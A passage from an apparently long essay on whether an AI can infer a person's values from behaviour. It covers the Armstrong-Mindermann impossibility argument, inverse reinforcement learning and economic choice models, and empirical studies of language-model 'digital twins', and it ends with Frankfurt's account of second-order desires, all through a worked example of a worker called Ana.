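3. Therefore, the degenerate explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million characters long. A degenerate explanation might take a few hundred more, and no explanation could take far fewer than a million. Another explanation starts from the correct account of Ana but reverses the sign of everything she values, then has the planner reverse it back before acting. This adds almost nothing to the length, so the truth about Ana and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

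This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the language. One could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the correct account of Ana and every other account is enormously long. The simplest explanation in that language would be the right one, but to design it you would already have to know what Ana values. Switching between two languages changes lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that construct the degenerate explanations are short. The result follows from that definition. Standard programming languages seem to meet it, though what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

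They also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue informally that a reasonable account has to give the size of every bias, and biases are intricate. For example, seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, shifts what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The broader argument doesn't depend much on this conjecture. If it's false, the correct account may be among the simplest, but the degenerate explanations and the correct account's own reversal would be too, so simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

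One could object that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it has worked well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, but they could also write down a degenerate alternative in which a single law dictates everything that happens. The shortest program for Ana's policy may well work by weighing things she cares about, because that is how her brain works, and the degenerate explanations may be short only because they contain this program. Even then, a builder would have to look inside the program to find the part that represents her values.

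Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She might want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She wants to win in the first case and lose in the second, but she calls in both. We could tell the two motives apart if we could see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but nothing in a brain is labelled "chance of winning", and an uploaded copy of Ana's brain would have no such labels either.

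### Ana's late evenings in numbers

The problem doesn't depend on bizarre planners. An ordinary habit is enough.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With two options and suitable units, the difference in value equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Ana works late with probability 0.8 and goes home with probability 0.2, so the log-odds are ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If she is noisily rational, she values working late 1.39 units more than going home.

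Now suppose that habit also affects her choice. At the end of the day she is already in her chair, and this adds 2 units towards staying that don't reflect her values. The habit and her values must still add up to 1.39, so her values contribute 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, which means she prefers going home by 0.61 units. Without the habit, she would stay with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.61), or about 35%.

| Push from habit towards staying | Value of staying minus value of going home | Late evenings in the log | Late evenings without the habit |
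|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a habit of leaving) | 2.39 | 80% | 92% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 80% | 35% |
| 3 | −1.61 | 80% | 17% |

Every row fits the log equally well, and ten more years of the same log wouldn't favour one over another. But the rows have different implications for the promotion. If the new job required her to work late every evening, she would lose her one free evening a week. That would be a gain of 1.39 units a week if she has no habit, but a loss of 0.61 if the habit contributes 2 units. A model that reproduces the log perfectly could therefore advise her for or against the promotion.

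### What economists can recover from choices

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. In what they call dynamic discrete choice, they estimate people's preferences from choices that affect their later options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this field alongside inverse reinforcement learning and shows that the two arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the formula I just applied to Ana.

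Inverse reinforcement learning explains her remaining evenings by treating her choice as partly random, while economists suppose that she had a reason the observer couldn't see, such as a headache or a concert. Both explanations give the same figure of 1.39.

That figure measures the total value of staying, including whatever Ana expects to follow from it. Suppose she dislikes late evenings by 0.61 units, but believes each one improves her chances of a senior title enough to be worth 2 units to her. The total is again 1.39. This ambitious Ana behaves the same way as the Ana with the habit and feels the same about the evening itself, but she wants the promotion.

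Choices supply far too few numbers to separate such accounts. If Ana faces ten situations with two actions in each, her behaviour consists of ten probabilities. By Rawat and Rust's count, an account of her rewards, her beliefs about consequences and her patience has 211 unknowns. Economists call a quantity identified if the data, together with the assumptions, allow only one answer. The review describes several ways to identify rewards:

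- **Known beliefs and patience, plus an anchor.** The researcher assumes how much the person discounts the future and what they expect each action to lead to, usually that their expectations match what really happens. In every situation, the researcher must also know the reward of one action, the anchor.
- **Known beliefs and patience, plus a formula.** Instead of using an anchor, the researcher assumes that rewards follow a formula with only a few unknowns.
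- **Two environments.** Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that rewards are identifiable, up to a constant, if one observes the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences.

Sometimes an anchor is easy to find. In a study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it, so quitting has a reward of zero. None of Ana's options has an obvious reward of zero, because even going home might mean dinner, sleep or a call from her father. If the researcher gets the anchor wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits her behaviour perfectly. Setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability always gives a perfect fit, and this is close to the greedy explanation.

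The two-environment method would work on the ambitious Ana. Suppose her firm announces that promotions will no longer depend on hours, and she believes it. The 2 units disappear and she stays late only 35% of the time. An Ana who enjoys late evenings would carry on at 80%, but so would an Ana who stays late out of habit. The method separates ambition from enjoyment by assuming that she chooses well given her beliefs, and a habit violates that assumption. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that researchers have done relatively little to adapt either field to people with limited rationality.

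These methods can still work very well when their assumptions are close to the truth. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumption that drivers want to reach their destination without wasting time is mostly true, and few people would dispute it.

### People who are still learning what they like

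Ana may not yet know what she would enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what they like, such as a viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer finds out how good each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can recover this learner's best option by always guessing the learner's most recent choice. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's total shortfall.

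The observer can't recover the rest of the learner's preferences. The proof uses the case of someone who always picks the same option. That person might value all the options equally, or might value only that one. The behaviour is optimal in both cases, so no method can tell them apart, and in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to the length of the record. Suppose Ana moved to her father's town, tried various ways of spending Sundays, and settled on spending every one with him. An observer would learn that this was her favourite, but not whether a slightly higher salary would have changed her mind.

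The observer can infer values more accurately if the learner is noisily rational and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. An option she picks one time in five must then be closer in value to her favourite than one she picks one time in a hundred. The observer takes the logarithm of how often she has made each choice and shifts the results equally so that they add up to a fixed total. With a total of zero, Ana's record gives 0.69 for staying and −0.69 for going home, a difference of 1.39 as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that. The observer's average error therefore falls towards zero, and four times as many evenings would roughly halve it.

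The guarantee holds only after Ana has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for options she rarely takes. This is a problem because people's firmest commitments concern things they never do. Ana has never abandoned her father for money, so there is no frequency from which to calculate how much money it would take. The proof also requires her lapses to be the kind of noise the model assumes. The method would count a habit that never faded as something she values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this model of choice doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

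### Normative assumptions

All the positive results so far depend on an assumption about how Ana's values lead to her behaviour, or about what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. Examples are "people usually want what they choose" and "tiredness distorts Ana's choices in the evening". *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from a fixed list of values and estimates how much weight each agent gives them, on the assumption that values are the main influence on what the agents do. The researchers test it on simulated firefighters and simulated route choices, where they can make sure that the assumption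 holds, which nobody can do for Ana.

People's shared judgments are one source of normative assumptions. We often think that a friend is acting against his own interests, and other friends often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation. A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions, so it is unlikely to conclude that Ana hates everything she does. The degenerate explanations are therefore probably not much of a practical danger for personal models.

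People sometimes disagree about how to explain behaviour or which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Slovic and Tversky (1974), whose participants disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Some people would call Ana's late evenings diligence, and others would say she can't set limits. A model that adopts the more common view may be wrong about her.

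Ana's testimony is another source of evidence. She says that she regrets the late evenings, which the log doesn't record. But saying so is also part of her policy, and some planner would produce that statement whatever she valued. To use it as evidence, we have to assume that what she says is a more reliable guide to her values than the hours she works. That is often sensible, although the order of the questions can change what people say about their values, as we would expect if they partly construct their preferences when asked. Some of her testimony can be checked. If she says that she stays because she can't face walking past her manager, we can see whether she leaves earlier when he is away.

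A builder can also change the situation. Suppose Ana moves to a desk in another building and her late evenings fall from 80% to 35%. A habit worth 2 units would explain the drop. But her policy always included what she does at the new desk, so someone could still insist that she values working late only in the old building. To reject that, we have to assume that a person's values don't normally depend on where she sits, which hardly anyone would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions like this one, combined with plenty of data, will be enough to infer the rest.

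### Whether a perfect predictor needs values

A builder might reply that he doesn't need to work out Ana's values, because a language model can imitate her without a reward function. If the model does exactly what she would have done, she gets the same result whatever her values are. This is a good reply for routine delegation, because a model that turns down invitations just as Ana would doesn't need a theory of why she turns them down.

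The case for relying on prediction is less convincing when Ana wants advice. If she asks whether to take the promotion, a perfect predictor can tell her that she will say yes when her manager asks her in the corridor, but she wants to know whether she should. The builder could have the model predict what she would say after a week's thought instead, but treating that answer as the one that expresses her values is a normative assumption, which the predictor can apply only if someone else supplies it.

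The same happens when the model is supposed to improve on Ana. A program that plays chess exactly like a certain player will blunder where he blunders. To help him play better, it has to treat the blunders as mistakes, which is easy because he obviously wants to win. Suppose Ana regularly forgets to allow for travel time when she arranges to visit her father. A perfect copy running her calendar would make the same mistake. Nearly everyone would want it to correct this, but whether it should also correct the late evenings depends on whether they are a mistake.

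Finally, a model may have to **act in situations she would never face**. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A controller trained by imitation then failed completely, while one trained on a reward that carried over to the new body learned to crawl. A personal model is also in a very different position from the person it copies. It might answer four hundred messages at once, and it never gets tired. If Ana stays at work until she is too exhausted to continue, a model that copied this rule would never stop. There may be no fact about what she would do in the model's position, but we can still say something about what she would want done.

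Inferring a reward function doesn't guarantee success in such cases either. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car that learned the wrong rewards in a city might drive well there but fail in the countryside. A complete policy also includes what Ana would do if she were manipulated. Armstrong and Mindermann use this kind of behaviour in defining when a machine overrides someone's preferences.

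However, some decisions don't require a complete account of Ana's values. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new situations are the same whichever of the competing reward functions is correct. In the promotion example, a builder needs to know only whether Ana's habit contributes more or less than 1.39 units, since that determines whether she would rather be at home.

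## How closely current models match the people they copy

Some decisions need only a rough idea of what Ana values, such as whether she would rather spend the evening at home than at work. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to imitate real people and compared the models' answers with the people's own. Early results looked very good, but later tests have been much less encouraging, mainly because they separate what a model gets right about one person from what it gets right about people in general.

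### The two-hour interview and the 85% figure

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 people representative of the US population, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, into a language model's prompt. Answering as that person, the model then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' opinions and habits. It also took a test of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and played economic games.

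People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues had participants answer again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's own consistency. Suppose Ana repeats 80 of her 100 answers and the model matches 68 of the 100. Its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%, which was the study's result for the General Social Survey. This figure measures the model's accuracy relative to people's own consistency, not the percentage of questions it answered correctly or how much of each person it captured.

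*Synthetic Personalities* summarises a later version of the study, in which models scored 83% with the interview alone and 86% with the interview plus survey answers. A model that had only demographic facts about the person scored 74%, so the two-hour interview added nine points. The scores were 80% on personality and 66% on the economic games. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a raw accuracy of 72.8% on the survey answers, against 79.5% for the people themselves. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 92%, and neither paper's summary explains why this differs from 86%.

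Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. If Ana tells the interviewer that she never goes to church, a survey question about churchgoing tests only whether the model can find that statement.

### How the average answer scores well

A model could reach 74% from a few demographic facts because people agree about a great deal. Suppose Ana and a colleague, Ben, rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a model always predicts the national average.

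| Statement | Average (the model's answer) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should keep their promises | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| I would lie to get a better job | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| I like my work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| I would be upset if I hurt a friend | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A parent who lives alone has a claim on my free time | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| I would move to another town for my family | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Most people can be trusted | 4 | 4 | 4 |
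| Cruelty to animals is wrong | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| I would rather have more money than more free time | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| I enjoy music | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The largest possible error on each statement is 6 points, or 60 in all. The model is wrong by 3, 2 and 1 points on three of Ana's answers, a total of 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 6/60 = 90%. Its accuracy for Ben is also 90%. But it has no information about either of them and makes the same predictions for both. Its errors about Ana all concern her father, her family and her time, which are the things someone advising her about the promotion would need to know about.

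Suppose a second model gets those three answers exactly right but is off by one point on the other seven. Its accuracy is 1 − 7/60, or about 88%, which is lower than that of the model that has no information about her.

A correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, can mislead in the same way. The average answers correlate with Ana's at 0.72 across the ten statements, simply because nearly everyone rates promises higher than lying. To find out whether a model distinguishes people, we have to check, for each statement, whether the people who rate it higher also get higher predictions. A model that gives everyone the same answer cannot do well on that test.

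### The Columbia study

Peng and colleagues used both measures. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues (2025) had collected from 2,058 Americans. Each person answered more than 500 questions in four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. More than half of the questions were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, pricing and well-known biases. In the dataset's first test, models built from these answers were 72% accurate, or 88% after dividing by people's own consistency.

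Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. The researchers put each person's full record of earlier answers in a prompt for the language model GPT-4.1, which then answered the new questions. They had specified 164 outcomes in advance. They also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and again with no personal data, and compared all the results with random answers.

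| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers scored 63%, so an accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Adding the full record to the demographic facts improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from nothing. It did improve the correlation, though only to about 0.20. If answers followed a bell curve, a model with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%. (The correlation with no personal data is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

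A record can help a model rank people without making its predictions more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only demographics might predict 3 for both. With the full records it might predict 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still one point off for each person. Getting the order right might be enough to find the customers most likely to buy something, but it would be less useful to Ana, who needs to know how much she would mind losing her Sundays.

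The correlation was also higher for personality and attitudes to helping others than for politics and questions on which one answer is more socially acceptable. The models tended to give the acceptable answer. This is a particular problem when recovering values, because people often have a respectable answer ready when asked what they care about. Ana might admit in an anonymous survey that she wants to outrank her former classmate, but a model of her would probably answer that she doesn't.

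### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the models distorted the people they represented. They call the first insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the models' answers varied less from person to person than the human answers did. On average, a full-record model's answer was 25% of the scale away from the real person's answer but only 17.5% from the answer the model gave with no personal data.

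The second is stereotyping. The full-record answers were closer still, at 13%, to those the model gave from demographics alone. Some of that closeness is expected when all the predictions cluster near the average. But if a model has 500 answers from Ana and still responds much as it would for any woman of her age, education and income, her other answers are having little effect on its predictions.

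Third, the models were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Because of this representation bias, a user can learn little from a good average score about how well a model would represent them.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The models' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' own answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more favourable to technology, for example by being more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. A model with this bias would make a sceptical person sound more trusting than they are.

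The fifth is hyper-rationality. The models tended to answer factual questions perfectly and made fewer of the usual human mistakes. They failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes people more likely to choose the original. They also showed no tendency to stick with a preselected option in a newly designed experiment, though they did in a famous one, probably because their training text described the result. A model of Ana might therefore account for the travel time she always forgets, even if nobody had decided that it should correct her.

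### How much of each person the models miss

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared language models with predicting that each participant would give the average of the other participants' answers to a question. They used four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the Columbia study. The average was a better predictor than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the language model reached 89.0%. A model can therefore have a normalised accuracy in the eighties and still have learned very little about each person.

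The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the average is available only if other people have already answered the same question, and nobody has surveyed the public about Ana's promotion. But the average is a good baseline. If it predicts a person's answers at least as accurately as a model does, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it has captured what distinguishes that person from others.

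Ahn and colleagues then measured individuation by subtracting the average from every answer. In the example above, Ana's answer about a parent who lives alone is 3 points above average and Ben's is 2 points below. The researchers correlated the real deviations with the predicted ones and squared the result to get a score from 0 to 100%. The language models scored between 1.8% and 10.8%. These small scores reflect some information about individuals. When the researchers matched each participant in the Columbia data with predictions made for someone else, the score fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%.

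Noise in people's answers, which no model could predict, explains only part of the language model's low score. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some of the questions twice, usually about four weeks apart, and about 61% of the variation in their deviations from the average was stable from one occasion to the next. A perfect predictor could therefore have scored 61%, while the language model scored 5%.

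Ahn and colleagues also divided the stable part in two. Some people give higher answers than others to almost every question, and this accounted for 6.4 of the 61 percentage points. The other 54.8 points depended on the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. The language model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. It recovered 13.4 of about 56 points on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 of about 50 points on the 29 other questions. The records included each person's political party and ideology, which probably helped with the policy questions.

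### More data and newer models

These results could mean that the records lack the relevant information or that the language models fail to use it. At least some of the information is there. A simple statistical formula that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the same records scored 15.4% on Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% on the Columbia data, against 5.3% and 4.4% for the language models. The formula had an advantage because it could learn from other participants how answers to the old questions relate to answers to the new one, but it still detected signs of individual differences that the language models had missed.

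Newer language models do not clearly match people more closely. When Peng and colleagues turned off GPT-4.1's randomness, the correlation rose to 0.23. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall. Centaur, a model trained to predict behaviour in psychology experiments, did worse. Cutting each person's record from about 128,000 characters to a 13,000-character summary made little difference.

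Further training on people's answers made GPT-4.1's predictions more varied without teaching it which answers belonged to whom. In the Columbia data, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the simulated people differed from one another almost as much as real people do. But the model recovered only 1.7 points of the question-specific differences, down from 4.3.

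*Synthetic Personalities* reports much better results. Its data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. For each of 500 people, three models that can run on a single graphics processor received up to 766 answers and predicted 183 others. With only demographics, Qwen 3's best configuration had a correlation of 0.30 across people between predicted and actual answers. With all the answers it reached 0.59, enough to rank two people correctly about 70% of the time. More data helped most on questions where the usual answer was a poor guide. Going from the smallest to the largest records raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of the questions and 2.2 on the easiest third.

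This shows that language models can extract a lot about individuals from survey records. It doesn't establish whether they can extract values, because only seven of the test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. The most common subjects were migration and integration, housing, employment, and income and taxes. The researchers also divided the questions at random between the records and the test, after removing near-duplicates. A model can make a good guess at someone's income from their job and working hours, but it's much harder to infer from Ana's other answers that she feels obliged to spend her Sundays with her father.

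### Voice, personality and liking

Survey answers are weak evidence of how a model would behave in conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues devised a game to test a system that imitates one of them in chat. The system drew on 434,085 messages from his conversations, along with his autobiography, a personality test and notes on his writing style. In each of ten rounds, a friend of his chatted with the system and with another friend who was imitating him, then guessed which was him. The friends chose the system seven times. When the system played against the man himself, they identified him correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

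That is partly because the task is hard even for people. When groups of three who knew each other well played without any AI, the interrogators found the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also close to chance. Interviews afterwards showed that most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of conscientiousness or extraversion. They rarely mentioned values. In the games with the system, one participant became suspicious when it ignored an insult, since the person it was imitating would have pushed back. The system may have ignored the insult because its prompt told it to stay on topic.

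Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study of a decade of private messages, in which fine-tuning was better at copying everyday chat style, while searching the stored messages was better at copying opinions and preferences.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether a person's ordinary writing reveals their personality. They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people, an average of 867 words per person, and asked the models to answer a 60-question Big Five test as each person would. They also ran the models without the posts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the posts reduced GPT-4's average error on agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60, but raised the smaller model Gemma's error on openness from 0.47 to 0.49. Across models and traits, the posts did not consistently help, and adding more text did not reliably reduce the error.

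The errors were larger for unusual people. GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model that describes everyone as fairly open would produce this pattern. These four models are old or small by current standards, so the exact errors matter less than the pattern, which matches the lack of individuation in the Columbia study.

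Ye and colleagues came closest to separating how a person talks from how they judge. They used recordings of video calls between strangers, who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. For each of 710 people, they gave a language model the person's age, sex, education, personality scores and excerpts from their other calls. They then simulated conversations between pairs who had really met, and had each model rate its partner as the real person would.

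The models' ratings based on the simulated conversations had some predictive value, correlating at 0.28 with how much the two people had liked each other on average, compared with 0.32 when the same model read the real conversation. But the models were poor at predicting which person had liked the other more. They were right in 53–54% of pairs, which could be luck, while comparing the two people's past ratings gave the right answer in 56%. The models also gave lower ratings, averaging below 4.5, while the real people averaged 6.0.

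In an exploratory second round, making the models talk more like the people they copy reduced the correlation from 0.28 to 0.09, though the method was crude and left the models repeating whole sentences in about 70% of conversations. Telling a model the person's average past rating raised its own ratings to 5.7, but the model relied too heavily on that number. When it was given someone else's average by mistake, its ratings had almost no relation to the person's own. A separate statistical formula, fitted to other people's calls to combine the model's answers with a person's past ratings, helped slightly.

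### Whether any of these tests measure values

The tests compare quite different things, and they use models of very different strength.

| Study | What it compares | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Attitudes, preferences, knowledge and choices | GPT-4.1; also GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and Centaur |
| Ahn and colleagues | Survey answers, political attitudes and responses in experiments | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3 and a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 |
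| *Synthetic Personalities* | Mostly work, housing, migration and income | Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Style and personality in chat | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | Big Five personality | GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral |
| Ye and colleagues | Liking for a conversation partner | Qwen 3.8 |

None of these studies focuses on moral judgment. The closest they come is measuring opinions that partly express values, such as support for a policy or willingness to pay more tax for other people's healthcare. These opinions are imperfect evidence of values, since two people who care equally about the sick may disagree about whether a tax would help them. Liking someone after a half-hour call is also an evaluation, but it is weak evidence of what a person is committed to.

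A more direct test would change one morally relevant detail of a choice at a time, as with Ana's job offer. Until someone runs that test on many people, the claim that a model has recovered someone's values rests mostly on its ability to predict other things about them.

### What personal records leave out

Part of the difficulty comes from the records. Even in ten years of messages, some of the most important things about Ana would appear rarely or not at all.

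**Unusual choices** leave few records because people rarely make them. Suppose Ana once turned down a well-paid job abroad a week after her father's fall. That decision reveals more about her than a hundred late evenings, but it takes up only a couple of messages among tens of thousands. A search may not find them, and a model trained on the whole archive will fit the late evenings better. Where records are sparse, the model predicts what most people in her position would do, which by definition is not the unusual choice.

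**Private reasons** are missing even when the choice is on record. When Ana declines a friend's invitation to go away for the weekend, she may write only "sorry, can't make it". She doesn't mention that it is her father's birthday, because the friend already knows or because she doesn't want to discuss it. The model might then attribute her refusal to work, and more refusals of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, as the impossibility theorem implies.

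A model may also miss **views that a person never voices**. Ana is ashamed of her rivalry with her classmate and has told nobody. Someone building a model of her can't tell from her silence whether she feels no rivalry, has never thought about it, or is hiding it. Judging by the Columbia study, the model would probably give the respectable answer if asked.

Close relationships may also leave less text than distant ones. Ana talks to her father at his kitchen table and on the phone, so an archive of her messages might contain more about her dentist than about him. In the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, half of the conversations had five messages or fewer. The author had also removed pictures, links and sensitive conversations to protect the 2,949 other people in it. That was right, but sensitive conversations are probably where people say what matters most to them.

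Summarizing people's answers can lose more information. One participant in the German panel chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six points, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. An automatic summary reduced this to the claim that she doesn't get annoyed, which would have fitted a milder answer equally well. Giving the models the original questions and answers instead of summaries improved accuracy but barely changed how well they ranked people.

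### Whether a few thousand bits would be enough

Gwern estimates that a few thousand bits could describe the main differences between people, if the builder asks the right questions. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A question with five equally popular answers provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so 500 such questions would provide about 1,160 bits if the answers were independent.

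The Twin-2K-500 records therefore contain almost as much data as Gwern has in mind, yet they produced a correlation of only 0.20. He could still be right, because the questions may have been the wrong ones. More than half measured just 26 aspects of personality, so many answers must have been partly predictable from others.

*Synthetic Personalities* tested one way of choosing better questions. It ranked them by entropy, which is high when people's answers are spread evenly over the options. A model given the highest-ranked questions first did no better than one given the same number of randomly chosen questions. This is evidence against choosing questions by entropy, but not against Gwern's conjecture in general. Two questions, such as those about monthly and annual pay, can each divide people evenly and still provide the same information. A good interviewer picks the next question based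 on the answers so far, and the study didn't test that.

The finding that most stable differences depend on the question also counts against the conjecture, but less than it appears to. Ahn and colleagues count every stable difference as question-specific except a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers overall. But a single trait can raise some answers and lower others, as when a conservative scores above average on one policy and below average on another. A modest number of traits could therefore produce much of the question-specific variation, and a modest number of bits could describe those traits.

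A simple formula can predict about a quarter of the stable differences in Twin-2K-500 from 500 answers (15.4 out of 61.2 points), and language models predict less. For Gwern to be right, better questions, or better use of the same answers, would have to recover most of the rest. That is possible, but no experiment supports it yet.

### Asking people compared with collecting their records

If the right questions matter so much, asking people about their values should work better than collecting what they have already written. The evidence supports this, although most of it is indirect.

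In Twin-2K-500, a person's answer to the same question a few weeks earlier recovered 58% of the stable question-specific part of their later answer, while the language model with its large record of their other answers recovered about 10%. Asking Ana whether she would put her father ahead of a promotion, while she can still answer, is therefore more informative than having a model predict it from her other answers. But a personal model is supposed to answer questions that nobody thought to ask, and for those there is no earlier answer.

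Answers to similar questions seem to help too. In the study of video calls, statistical predictions of liking from questionnaires had a correlation of 0.24 with the real ratings. Adding people's ratings from their other calls raised it to 0.33. The interviews that Park and colleagues conducted raised normalised accuracy from 74% to 83%. The Facebook posts gave no consistent improvement, but they were much shorter than the interviews, and the models and tests were different, so we can't tell whether asking people questions made the difference.

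None of these studies compares a model built from interviews with one built from an equal amount of the same people's ordinary writing, using the same questions about values. That experiment would be fairly easy to run, but it would have to allow for the fact that people flatter themselves when questioned and sometimes construct an answer to fit the question. Messages have the advantage that Ana wrote them without a researcher in mind, but an interviewer can follow up a vague answer, ask why she turned down the job abroad, and find out what she thinks of her own late evenings.

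## What the person's own reflective endorsement adds

Reflective endorsement is standing by a desire, value or decision after considering it. When Ana tells an interviewer that she regrets her habit of staying late, she withholds that endorsement from it. Most people would agree that a model of her should take this into account, but there are several possible reasons why. Her judgment may be good evidence of what she values, it may help make something her value in the first place, and it may be what entitles a model to act for her.

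### Frankfurt, Watson and Korsgaard

*Free Will* (Watson 1982) reprints two papers that shaped the modern discussion, Harry Frankfurt's from 1971 and Watson's own from 1975. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as go home, from second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, another desire. He is mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

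A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it, and Frankfurt doesn't count this kind of second-order desire as a volition. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave a drug so that he knows what it is like, but doesn't want to take it. Ana might similarly write to a friend that she wishes she could long for country life as he does. A model that read this as a plan to move to the country would be wrong.

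Frankfurt's main example is three addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and always fights it. Another is delighted with it and would revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants this desire to move him. All three always take the drug, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their behaviour. Ana is a mild version of the reluctant addict. Something keeps her in her chair at eight in the evening, but she wants to act on her desire to go home. On Frankfurt's account she identifies with that desire, which makes it more truly her own even though she usually doesn't act on it.

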